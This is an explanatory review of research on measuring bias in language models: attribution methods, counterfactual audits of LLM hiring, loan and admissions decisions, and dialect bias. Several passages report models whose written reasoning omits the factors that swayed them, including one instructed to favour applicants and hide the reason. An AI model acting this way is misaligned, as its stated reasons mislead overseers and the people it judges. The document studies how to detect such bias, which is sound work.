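In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of attribution scores as bias detectors. They took comments that mention race, gender or religion from two collections of online comments, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, and left out those with slurs, since a slur is fair evidence of toxicity. They trained two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify the comments, and asked three generative models (Llama3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) whether each comment was toxic.

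For every prediction, they measured individual unfairness by swapping the comment's sensitive tokens for those of each other group:

IU(x) = |f(x) − average of f(x′) over the other groups|

Here f is the probability of the class the model chose for the original comment. If "Christian" has a weight of 0.10 in the toy classifier and "Jewish" has 0.20, the swapped sentences score 0.40 and 0.50. Their average is 0.45, so the individual unfairness of the original is 0.15. Averaging can hide a difference, because swapped scores of 0.40 and 0.80 would give an unfairness of zero.

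The researchers then computed attribution scores with 16 variants of 11 methods. For each comment, they kept only the sensitive token score with the largest absolute value and called it the "sensitive token reliance". If attribution can detect bias, comments with high reliance should also have high individual unfairness. They calculated the correlation between the two measures separately for each combination of social group and predicted class, then averaged the absolute values.

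The table gives some of their results for race in Civil Comments. It also shows each method's faithfulness on one common test, which masks the highest-scoring tokens and measures how far the model's prediction falls.

| Method | Faithfulness, BERT | Correlation with unfairness, BERT | Faithfulness, Qwen3-4B | Correlation with unfairness, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 13.16 | 0.62 | 20.05 | 0.27 |
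| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.79 | 0.66 | 22.48 | 0.26 |
| Attention weights | 4.50 | 0.62 | 10.34 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 4.82 | 0.50 | 12.30 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.77 | 0.06 | 11.41 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | 4.81 | 0.57 | 12.33 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 10.68 | 0.45 | 14.21 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP | 5.99 | 0.21 | 11.49 | 0.02 |
| DecompX | 16.08 | 0.40 | – | – |

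Occlusion did best on BERT, and L2-norm gradient methods did best on Qwen3-4B. Wang and colleagues found similar patterns in other models, in the Jigsaw comments, and in a small test on tweet sentiment. They conclude that these methods detect biased predictions effectively. The BERT results support this, but the best method for Qwen3-4B had a correlation of 0.32, which corresponds to only about 10% of the variation in unfairness, so it would miss many biased predictions.

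Taking the mean instead of the L2 norm usually made detection much worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the direction of each token's effect being hard to determine. A method's faithfulness did not predict its success. DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through BERT's layers, was the most faithful method on BERT but had a lower correlation than plain attention weights. The researchers point out that the faithfulness test covers all the tokens in a text, whereas reliance covers only the sensitive ones. The test also masks words, while individual unfairness depends on swapping them.

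### How much of the success is built in?

Occlusion measures how much the output changes when "Muslim" is deleted, and individual unfairness measures how much it changes when "Muslim" is replaced with "Christian". The two measures are so similar that some correlation between them is almost guaranteed.

Deleting a word and swapping it for another can give different results. If the toy classifier gave every religion a weight of 0.30, deleting "Muslim" would lower the score by 0.30, but replacing it with another religion would leave the score unchanged. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) describes a method that produces this result by design. It replaces every identity term with a single token meaning "some identity", so two comments that differ only in that term become identical to the model. Individual unfairness is then zero, but the shared token can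 still have a large occlusion score. The model can also still discriminate through other words associated with a group.

A less obvious link comes from the way classifiers produce probabilities. Many add up evidence into an internal score z and convert it to a probability with 1/(1 + e^−z). Suppose an identity term adds 1 to z and its replacement adds only 0.5, in every text. The effect on the probability still depends on how certain the classifier was:

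| Text | Original probability | After deletion | After swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline (z = 0.5) | 62% | 38% | 50% |
| Clear-cut (z = 4) | 98% | 95% | 97% |

Both changes are large in the borderline text and small in the clear-cut one. The gradient of the probability is also about 13 times as large in the borderline text for every word, including "the". A gradient score could therefore pick out comments with high individual unfairness partly by picking out those the model is unsure about.

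Two of the study's results fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues tried normalizing the scores, which would remove a scale factor shared by all the words in a text, but the raw scores worked best. They also split 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions into halves by gradient score. The average unfairness was 5.02 percentage points in the upper half and 0.09 in the lower half, as one would expect if the model was nearly certain about most of the predictions in the lower half.

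Other results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Attention weights do not depend on the slope of the final probability, yet their correlation on BERT was 0.62. KernelSHAP removes words as occlusion does, but it did poorly on both models, perhaps because its estimates are noisy. A good control would predict unfairness from the model's uncertainty alone, or from the scores of ordinary words, and measure how much the sensitive token's score adds.

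There is also the practical objection that a tester needs a list of sensitive tokens to compute reliance, and can often use that list to swap the tokens and measure unfairness directly. Occlusion took 4.2 seconds per comment on Qwen3-4B because it reruns the model for every token, whereas swapping a term that marks one of two racial groups takes a single extra run.

Attribution is more useful when there is no simple swap. For example, the counterpart of "Christians go to church" is "Jews go to temple", which changes two words. Attribution can also help when the word list is incomplete. Wang and colleagues computed reliance from only five pronouns but measured unfairness with 222 words per gender, and detection was almost as good.

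### Choosing the fairest model

A company might also use attribution to choose between models. Wang and colleagues tested this on seven versions of each older model and four of each generative one, including versions they had tried to make fairer. They ranked the versions by average reliance on sensitive tokens in a small validation set, then compared that ranking with one based on individual unfairness in separate test comments.

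No attribution method consistently did as well as simply measuring individual unfairness on the validation set. For the generative models in the main results, this measurement ranked every version correctly. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against choosing models by attribution scores. They suggest that methods for reducing bias also change how a model's attributions behave, which makes scores from different versions hard to compare.

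The toy classifier shows how a comparison can go wrong even when the scores are exact. Model A gives "Muslim", "Christian" and "Jewish" a weight of 0.30 each. Model B gives "Muslim" 0.10 and the other two zero. Swapping one of these words for another never changes A's output, while B's average individual unfairness is 0.07. Yet B looks fairer when the models are compared by average reliance, which is 0.03 for B and 0.30 for A over equal numbers of texts about each group.

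The study covers attribution as a training tool too, and reports that penalizing reliance on sensitive tokens reduced several kinds of bias.

### Language models and people as judges

A developer could ask a language model whether a prediction was biased. Wang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions about race, using Qwen3-4B itself and the larger GPT-OSS-120B as judges. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 predictions, which were less unfair on average than the rest. Their individual unfairness averaged 0.065 percentage points, compared with 2.59 for the predictions it did not flag.

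GPT-OSS-120B did better, flagging 399 predictions with an average unfairness of 4.42 points, against 2.35 for the rest. The researchers also had each judge choose the five words that most influenced the prediction, and counted a prediction as biased if those words included a sensitive token. The predictions Qwen3-4B flagged this way averaged 3.55 points, against 1.49 for the rest. The gradient scores separated the predictions much more clearly, with 98% of all the unfairness in the higher-scoring half.

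The comparison favours attribution in some ways. The gradient method had access to the model's internals, while the judges were given only text, without a swapped version of the comment. The judges were also asked whether stereotypes had influenced an answer, which is not quite what individual unfairness measures. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Even so, Qwen3-4B's result is a good reason not to rely on a small model's account of its own bias.

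Attribution scores gave people some help in judging bias. In a study with six annotators and 48 comments, ratings of bias correlated at 0.43 with individual unfairness when the annotators saw absolute occlusion scores, and at 0.34 when they saw signed ones. The explanations they found easiest to interpret, L2 norms of input × gradient, gave a correlation of only 0.12. These figures are rough because there were so few comments, but they suggest that an explanation can be easy to interpret without being informative.

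### The bias attribution score

The methods so far need a prediction to explain, such as "toxic". But researchers often test a language model by checking which of two sentences it assigns a higher probability. Gamboa and Lee (2024) developed a score for this kind of test in *A Novel Interpretability Metric for Explaining Bias in Language Models*. They used 231 sentence pairs about gender and sexual orientation from CrowS-Pairs, a set of stereotypes. One pair is "Women are too emotional to be good scientists" and the same sentence about men.

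The score applies to the words that both sentences share. For "emotional", the method hides the word in each sentence and has the model predict what belongs there. It then compares the two predictions with the right answer:

b(u) = D(P_more, G) − D(P_less, G)

P_more is the model's distribution over possible words in the more stereotypical sentence, and P_less is its distribution in the other. G gives the hidden word u a probability of 1. D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Because G puts everything on one word, the distance depends only on p, the probability that the model gives to that word:

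D = √[1 − ((1 + p)/2) log₂(1 + p) + (p/2) log₂ p]

In an example from Gamboa and Lee, a model gives "emotional" a probability of 0.9 in the sentence about women and 0.6 in the one about men. The distances are 0.23 and 0.49, so the score is 0.23 − 0.49 = −0.26. A negative score means the word is more probable in the stereotypical sentence. (The 2024 paper prints one inequality backwards, but its results follow this reading.) If the average over all shared words is negative, the model counts as preferring the stereotype.

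This works for models like BERT, which use the words on both sides of a gap. Generative models predict each word only from the words before it, so for them the method uses only the earlier part of each sentence. Any shared word before the changed one must then score zero, because its context is the same in both versions.

Overall, the seven models preferred the stereotypical sentence between 58% and 68% of the time. Gamboa and Lee then sorted the words by meaning. Words about crime, intimate relationships and helping often had negative scores. In ALBERT, a relative of BERT, 70% of the crime words had negative scores.

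Their main example needs a more cautious reading. One version of the sentence claims that lesbians are "more likely" to molest children than straight women, and the other says "less likely". "Molest" had the most negative score in ALBERT, −0.197, and the researchers suggest that the model may have learned homophobic associations with crime. But both versions are about lesbians and differ only in "more" and "less". ALBERT might assign "molest" a higher probability after "more likely to" whatever the group. Testing the same pair with a different group would help to settle this.

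In the pair about scientists, changing "men" to "women" alters the model's predictions, and b(u) measures how much it alters the prediction at "emotional". The score does not measure a word's influence as an occlusion score does, so it does not show that "emotional" caused the biased choice.

### Results in Filipino

Words in Filipino often combine several units of meaning, and tokenizers split them accordingly. "Nakikipagtalik", which means roughly "being intimate with someone", has five. In *Bias Attribution in Filipino Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025) adapted the score by averaging it over a word's tokens. They applied it to four models and 204 sentence pairs written for the Philippines.

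Words for relationships, people and objects were most often associated with stereotypical choices. Between 55% and 62% of words for general relationships, such as "friend", had negative scores in each model. In the English results, many of the words associated with stereotypical choices described actions, which Gamboa and colleagues interpret as a sign that models handle the two languages differently. But the test sentences also differed, so the contrast could come from the stereotypes in each test set. The researchers also machine-translated the Filipino words before sorting them by meaning, which they acknowledge may have introduced errors.

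The categories are also small. The minimum size was ten words, and the percentages for clothes and belongings in GPT-2 (73% negative, 18% zero and 9% positive) match a category of 11 words split 8, 2 and 1. When researchers rank many small categories and report the top ten, some will rank highly by chance.

The individual examples don't always fit the themes either. In a sentence about Mr. Reyes reprimanding his female helper, the word for "reprimand" scored −0.0065 and the word for "helper" −0.0032, but the grammatical marker "ang" scored +0.0078, further from zero than either. In a sentence about a gay man, the paper describes "nakikipagtalik" as the word with the most negative score, at −0.0315, but its table gives −0.040 for "at" ("and"). Two words before the changed one have scores of about 0.00000001 and −0.00000002. The table labels one as reducing bias and the other as increasing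 it, although both scores are zero apart from rounding.

### Preferences of the methods themselves

An attribution score may partly reflect the method that produced it. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this by training BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on randomly labeled sequences of 20 tokens, some containing only periods and commas. The models had nothing to learn and performed at about chance level, so an unbiased attribution method should pick each position as the most important about equally often.

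The researchers recorded the top-scoring token in each test sequence, for six attribution methods and ten random seeds per model. They then measured how far the resulting distribution was from uniform, again with the Jensen–Shannon distance. For sequences of periods and commas, the plain gradient was 0.53 from uniform on BERT and 0.66 on ModernBERT, where it strongly favored the first token. Integrated gradients were much closer to uniform across positions, at 0.11 and 0.16, but on ModernBERT they ranked periods highest more often than commas.

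The scores also varied by model. On average, they showed similar or less preference for particular positions on ModernBERT than on BERT, but more preference for particular tokens. A network trained on random labels might really respond more to its first token, so distance from uniform combines any bias in the model with bias in the method. Disagreement between methods on the same model is better evidence that some of the preference comes from the method. The plain gradient usually differed most from the other methods.

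Two common faithfulness tests did not detect the problem. Their results were close to zero for every method, because the models had learned nothing that removing a token could disrupt.

A second experiment used real sentences, some of which described causes and effects. Kamp and colleagues joined three sentences of the same kind into a text, in all six possible orders, so that each sentence appeared equally often in each position. The models now classified the texts almost perfectly, and the position preferences were smaller. On BERT, attribution scores were still slightly higher for the last sentence.

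Wang and colleagues compared the scores of sensitive tokens across many comments, where a tendency to score early words higher mostly adds noise. That may be why plain gradients could do well in their study. The tendency is a bigger problem for a developer who wants to know which word in one comment was responsible, because "Muslim" could score highest only because it is the first word. A simple check is to move the word elsewhere in the sentence, where the grammar allows, and score it again.

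### Agreement between methods

Another possible check is to use several methods and trust the words they agree on. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* argues that agreement between integrated gradients and Shapley values makes a finding about fairness less likely to be an artifact of one method. Results from Kamp and colleagues give this some support, since the method that differed most from the others was usually also the furthest from uniform.

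In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) trained language models so that their answers and their explanations of those answers would depend on the same words. Improvements measured with LIME, which removes words at random and fits a simple model to the results, did not carry over to integrated gradients, or vice versa. They conclude that the two methods capture different notions of relevance. If so, there is no reason to expect the methods to agree, even when both work properly.

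*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attribution scores with the effects of direct interventions, and found that how closely methods agreed with one another did not indicate how closely they matched those effects. The study scored features inside a network, so its results may not apply fully to words. Its attributions were much better at recovering sentiment added to the input than at locating sentiment deleted from it. Word scores have a similar limitation. If a hiring model marks down applicants whose CVs do not mention military service, most of them women, the missing words cannot receive a score.

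## Audits of large language models that make decisions about people

Audits of large language models often compare the model's decisions on the original and edited versions of an application. For example, an auditor can add a word to a CV and see whether the hiring decision changes.

One reason to audit a model by comparing its decisions is that the auditor needs only yes-or-no answers. Gradient methods need the model's parameters, which companies usually keep private, and even the probabilities of possible answers may be unavailable. When Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, OpenAI's interface often did not give them the probability of every word they wanted to compare, so they had to modify their method for some experiments.

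Another reason is that many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same resume under two names, and it accepted Tamika Williams but rejected Todd Baker. Both answers noted about 20 years of IT experience, some of it supervising staff, and a mostly military or government background. The model concluded that these strengths outweighed its concerns about Williams, but gave the background as a reason to reject Baker.

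The model predicts its final "No" from its own reasoning as well as from the resume. Attribution scores for that word could therefore be highest for the remarks about Baker's background, even if the name led the model to write them. Karvonen and Marks found tentative evidence of this when they traced models' outputs back to internal features. In models that reasoned first, tracing from a layer about 70% of the way through the network surfaced features related to race and gender more effectively than tracing from the final answer. They examined few models and warn that they may have picked out patterns by chance. Editing the resume avoids the problem because the model writes new reasoning for each version, so the comparison includes any effect the edit has through the reasoning.

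### Having a model propose the edits

An auditor who chooses the edits by hand will find only the biases they think to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated that choice to look for "unverbalized biases", which are factors that change a model's decisions but that the model does not cite as reasons. The paper uses "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair.

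Their pipeline groups a set of applications into ten clusters of similar texts and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications and suggests concepts that might affect a decision, without access to any of the tested model's answers. For each concept, the language model writes one instruction for adding or strengthening the concept and another for removing or weakening it. Applying each instruction separately to an application produces a pair of versions.

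The edits can change more than intended, so another language model checks them. This check removed 42% of the proposed concepts. The model's ratings were within one point of human ratings in 80% of cases, so some flawed edits probably passed.

The tested model then decides on both versions of each application. The pipeline starts with 20 applications per cluster and doubles that number at each stage, dropping concepts that have little chance of reaching statistical significance.

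### Testing whether an edit matters

Suppose that a bank's model decides on 1,000 loan applications, each in a formal and an informal version, with these invented results:

| | Informal version approved | Informal version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Formal version approved | 600 | 50 |
| Formal version rejected | 20 | 330 |

The approval rate is 65% for the formal versions and 62% for the informal ones, so the effect is 3 percentage points. McNemar's test asks whether this could be chance. It ignores the 930 applications that got the same decision twice and compares the 50 that gained from formal writing with the 20 that lost:

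χ² = (50 − 20)² / (50 + 20) = 12.9

If formality made no systematic difference, decisions would flip about equally often in each direction, and an imbalance at least this large would occur about three times in 10,000 (p = 0.0003).

A pipeline that tests many concepts will find some large imbalances by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of concepts tested. The formality result passes the threshold for 50 concepts, which is 0.001, but fails the threshold for 200, which is 0.00025.

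Looking at the results after every stage gives chance another opportunity, so the threshold starts out much stricter:

threshold = 2 × [1 − Φ(z/√t)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, t is the share of the applications used so far, and z is the cut-off for the full set, which is 3.29 for a final threshold of 0.001. Halfway through, a concept needs a p-value below about 0.000003 to count as significant. Stopping early, when a concept had already reached significance or seemed unlikely to, saved about a third of the cost.

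### Checking what the model gives as its reasons

For pairs in which the decision flipped, a language model checks whether the reasoning cites the concept. Using a fact from the application as a reason counts as citing it, and so does dismissing it as irrelevant, but just repeating it does not. If the reasoning cites the concept in more than 30% of flipped pairs, the pipeline drops the concept. This model's judgments matched human judgments on 84 of 100 samples, and most of its errors were false detections.

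Claude Sonnet 4 evaluated two versions of each of 2,500 loan applications. The versions differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision differed between versions. In one pair, it called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in one version and said that good credit outweighed it in the other.

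The 12.4% figure may understate how often the model cited religion when religion mattered. The published p-value implies that about 350 decisions flipped, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If the model's answers vary from run to run, some of these would have flipped without any edit. McNemar's test allows for that, because random flips are equally likely in either direction. But if all 130 flips against the minority religion were random, probably about 130 of the flips in its favour were too, which leaves about 90 due to religion. The model cited religion in about 43 flipped cases, so it could have done so in nearly half of the cases where religion made the difference.

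Random variation also complicates audits of a model's reasoning. *MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) changed only the pronouns in medical questions and compared the explanations that GPT-4.1 wrote. Their average similarity was about 0.85, where 1 means the same meaning, and some explanations stressed different symptoms although the diagnosis was the same. The main results do not include a comparison of two answers to an unchanged question, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the pronouns.

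### Results for seven models

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025: two sizes of Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. The hiring test used 1,336 resumes paired with job descriptions. They also tested the models on 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications, all synthetic.

| Task | Applicants favoured | Models | Effect (percentage points) |
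|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | People with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Racial or ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Members of minority religions | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | People proficient in English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | People who write formally | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
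| Admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Racial or ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

Forty of the 51 individual effects behind this table round to 3, 4 or 5 points. The pipeline often tested the same bias in several ways, so the 51 effects represent fewer than 51 separate biases. For gender in hiring, it changed pronouns in one test, changed "Neil" to "Neila" in another and added phrases such as "male Director" in a third.

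Only 67% of the reported biases have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, which is odd because each bias passed a much stricter significance test. This is possibly because the intervals don't account for the pairing. In the invented loan example, a paired interval for the 3-point effect runs from 1.4 to 4.6 points. Treating the two versions as separate groups of 1,000 applicants gives a wider interval, from −1.2 to 7.2 points.

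The effects of language ability and formal writing are the best argument for automating the search, because earlier manual audits had not covered them. QwQ-32B favored Spanish speakers even though the job description did not mention languages, and a follow-up test suggested that this was not simply a preference for multilingual people. These factors did not consistently affect decisions in the other tasks. When the researchers repeated the loan test on the smaller Gemma model with five random seeds, they found a gender bias in all five runs and an effect of English proficiency in four.

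A model's absence from the table is weak evidence that it is fair. The concept may never have come up in that model's run, or the pipeline may have dropped it because the model mentioned it too often. Grok brought up one race-related concept in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The pipeline counts such a dismissal as citing the factor, so it would drop the concept even if the applicant's background still swayed the decision. The researchers also instructed the larger Gemma model to favour certain applicants and hide the reason. The pipeline detected 85% of these hidden biases.

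### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

Arcuschin and colleagues took their resumes from Karvonen and Marks, who had found larger effects in hiring. Earlier audits had suggested that a short instruction against discrimination removes most bias. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this for simple prompts, where four open-weight models' interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by about 2 percentage points or less. They then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of company culture from the employer's careers page. With details from Meta's page, Mistral Small 24B's difference rose from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. Across all models and prompts, race and gender differences reached 12 points.

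GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no with Meta's details in the prompt. Asking the models for a brief explanation before their answer removed the measurable difference. The difference came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers used an older Claude model for that test because Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone.

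Part of the change may have occurred because the models became more selective. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with the simple prompt and 40% with the realistic one, while Gemma 2's rate fell from 95% to 80%. When a model accepts almost everyone, few candidates are close enough to the cut-off for a name to change the result. The added detail may therefore have exposed an existing preference. Either way, a company that tested only the simple prompt would have missed the preference.

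Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the bias. In a further test with a slightly less strict cut-off, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the name and pronouns changed its decision on 63 resumes, and its reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of those cases. Removing names would not have eliminated the bias either. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous resumes, the models favoured candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory.

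### Cues spread across a whole text

An auditor can point to a college name in a text, but dialect is harder to locate because it involves spelling, grammar and word choice throughout. Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of dialect without mentioning race, by comparing tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) with Standard American English versions that had the same meaning. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".

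One audit covered 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for AAVE and 22.8% for standard English. But when the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions.

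Individual features of AAVE, such as "finna" for "about to", were enough to evoke stereotypes, and texts with more of these features evoked stronger ones. Scoring one word at a time could still miss the effect. Suppose a model marks a writer down whenever a text contains at least two dialect features. If a text has four, removing any one of them changes nothing, so each has an occlusion score of zero, even though rewriting all four would change the decision.

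Newer models also respond to dialect. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on Wikipedia texts in seven dialects and their standard German translations. In one task, a model read texts by two writers, described each writer, and then assigned one a job such as farmworker and the other a job such as psychiatrist. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, meaning it gave the dialect writer the job requiring less education more than 95% of the time.

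Spelling errors alone don't seem to explain the bias that dialect produces in models' outputs. Bui and colleagues introduced errors into about half of the words in standard German texts. When models had to match adjectives to writers, these texts produced less bias than real dialect for every trait except friendliness. Hofmann and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about AAVE using their own noisy texts.

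GPT-5 Mini's score of 0.91 could reflect only a slight preference, because the model had to give the two writers different jobs and even a slight preference could produce the same choice every time. To measure the effect of such comparisons, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness, first separately and then side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, comparing the tweets directly raised the average effect size by 52%. Other Llama models did not consistently show this increase when the prompt left the dialect unnamed, so the effect may not hold for every model.

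In both newer studies, naming the dialect often increased the bias. Both teams contrast this with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models generate positive statements about African Americans when asked about them directly. However, Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group, whereas the newer studies named a dialect. Developers may have trained models to avoid negative statements about race without doing the same for dialects.

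### The same cue in different settings

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, compared how ten open-weight models describe the same speaker as a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate. They took 260 statements in AAVE and standard American English, had a language model write versions in Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and measured the probability of adjectives such as "unreliable" after each. The table shows how much the probability of negative adjectives typically changed compared with standard American English.

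| Setting | AAVE | Nigerian Pidgin | Nigerian Standard English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | +3% | +20% | −7% |
| Neighbour | +24% | +9% | −21% |
| Roommate | +22% | +12% | −16% |

Pidgin had the largest increase for tenants, and AAVE had the largest for neighbours and roommates. An audit of tenant screening alone would have found almost no effect of AAVE on negative adjectives, although AAVE made positive ones less likely.

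These results are word probabilities, not decisions, and the effects were only modestly larger than those of trivial changes such as "likes red" to "likes blue". Pidgin also made many positive adjectives more likely, including "reliable". For neighbours and roommates, Nigerian Standard English made negative adjectives much less likely and barely changed positive ones, which favours the speaker. Abdullah and Orji say that the models penalized Nigerian Standard English in these cases, but they averaged positive and negative adjectives together.

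The information a model has about a person also affects its bias. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) had six models act as school counsellors and answer questions about 900 short descriptions of students. They compared "a student" with 14 labels, such as "low-income student", and collected 243,000 answers on four-point scales. The average bias was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete measures such as grades and attendance. DeepSeek Reasoner was an exception, with a bias of 0.29 points in favour of labelled students even when the descriptions included average grades and attendance.

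More detail went with less bias in the counselling results and more bias in the hiring results, but the two sets of prompts added different kinds of detail. The counselling prompts added facts about the student, which gave the models something else to base a judgment on. The hiring prompts added facts about the employer, which were irrelevant to whether a candidate was qualified.

The effect of a label could reverse depending on how the student was described. When the description was vague but positive, the models' responses attributed difficulties to a lack of effort 0.25 points more for immigrant students than for unlabelled students. When the description gave average grades and attendance, the responses were 0.30 points more sympathetic to immigrant students. The two descriptions differ in tone as well as precision, so precision may not fully explain the reversal.

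Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on requests such as loan applications. They estimated how a Moroccan background changed the odds of approval compared with a European-American one. In English, stating the background raised the odds by about 1%, while a typical Moroccan name raised them by 23%. In Dutch the pattern reversed, with the statement raising the odds by 24% and the name by 4%. An auditor who tested only names in Dutch would have seen little of the effect.

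### Explaining why a model responds to an edit

As with any counterfactual pair, these audits show that an edit changed the decision, but not why the model tends to respond to it. In the Meta test, the models' bias in favour of Black and female candidates stayed about the same size after Karvonen and Marks deleted the company's language about diversity, which had seemed the likely cause. They also found the bias with a description of the software company Palantir.

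They then edited the models' internal activations, the numbers that a network computes as it reads a text. For race, they compared average activations for texts about Black and white people, and took the difference as a direction u, scaled to length 1. At every layer and token, they moved the activations v to the midpoint b along that direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

The researchers made a similar edit for gender at the same time, and together the two edits reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every test on open-weight models, and usually below 1. The edits also reduced the preference for candidates linked to historically Black colleges, although the researchers had found the directions using a separate set of texts that did not rely on college names. This is good evidence that the college line affected decisions partly through the models' internal representation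 of race. It does not explain how training connected that representation with a decision to interview.

Adamczyk and colleagues attribute bias to specific training decisions because the six models they tested behaved so differently. GPT-5.2 showed little bias, for example, while Grok 4.1 Fast favoured affluent students and marked down poorer ones. But the models differ in data, architecture, size and tuning, so comparing them cannot establish which of these caused the different behaviour.

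Hofmann and colleagues suggest, more specifically, that dialect bias comes from mockery of AAVE in web text. Developers filter out openly racist material but have no comparable way to remove prejudice about dialect. The researchers' comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback, partly supports this explanation. GPT-3.5 showed more favourable open stereotypes about African Americans than GPT-3 did, but the stereotypes evoked by dialect did not change significantly. To test whether the mockery contributes to the bias, researchers would have to train models with and without it.

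## Proofs and counterexamples on what word scores can establish

Researchers can prove some limits of word scores from the formulas behind them, without training a model. The best-known result concerns integrated gradients and SHAP, the most common way of applying Shapley values to models.

### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a limit on every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus a reference output. The reference is the output at the baseline for integrated gradients, and the average output over a set of reference inputs for SHAP. A method is linear if the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' scores.

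Suppose a developer wants to know how a model f responds when one feature of an input x changes slightly. The answer is either H₀ (the output stays the same) or H₁ (it rises). The developer sees only the attribution scores and uses some rule h to choose between the two answers. In slightly simplified notation, the theorem states that for every such rule:

lowest Pr(h chooses H₀) over models in H₀ + lowest Pr(h chooses H₁) over models in H₁ ≤ 1

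A coin toss that ignores the scores reaches ½ + ½ = 1, so in the worst case no rule does better than guessing.

A model with one feature shows why. It rates job applications by how formal the writing is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The applicant's writing is at 0.5, and the reference applicants are spread evenly over the scale. With only one feature, completeness fixes its score at f(0.5) minus the average of f:

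| Model | Output at 0.5 | Average output | Score | Effect of slightly more formal writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 everywhere | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | None |
| Output equals formality | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Output rises |
| 0.5 between 0.4 and 0.6, 0 elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | None |

The first two models have the same score, but only the second responds to a small change. The third has the highest score and doesn't respond at all.

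The general proof uses the same trick. It starts with any model and adds a function g that depends on one feature, equals zero near x and averages c over the reference inputs. This leaves the model's behaviour near x unchanged. By completeness, the feature's score in g is 0 − c = −c, so by linearity its score in the combined model changes by −c. Since c can be any number, any behaviour near x can occur with any score, and a model in H₀ can therefore have the same scores as a model in H₁. If the rule chooses H₁ with probability p given those scores, it is right with probability 1 − p for the first model and p for the second, which add up to 1.

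This argument requires features that vary continuously, reference inputs that lie outside the region near x, and a class of models flexible enough to include the combined model. Neural networks easily meet the last condition. Text meets the first less well, because a word is either present or absent. Embeddings are continuous, but a language model normally receives only the embeddings of real tokens. The experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues did not use text.

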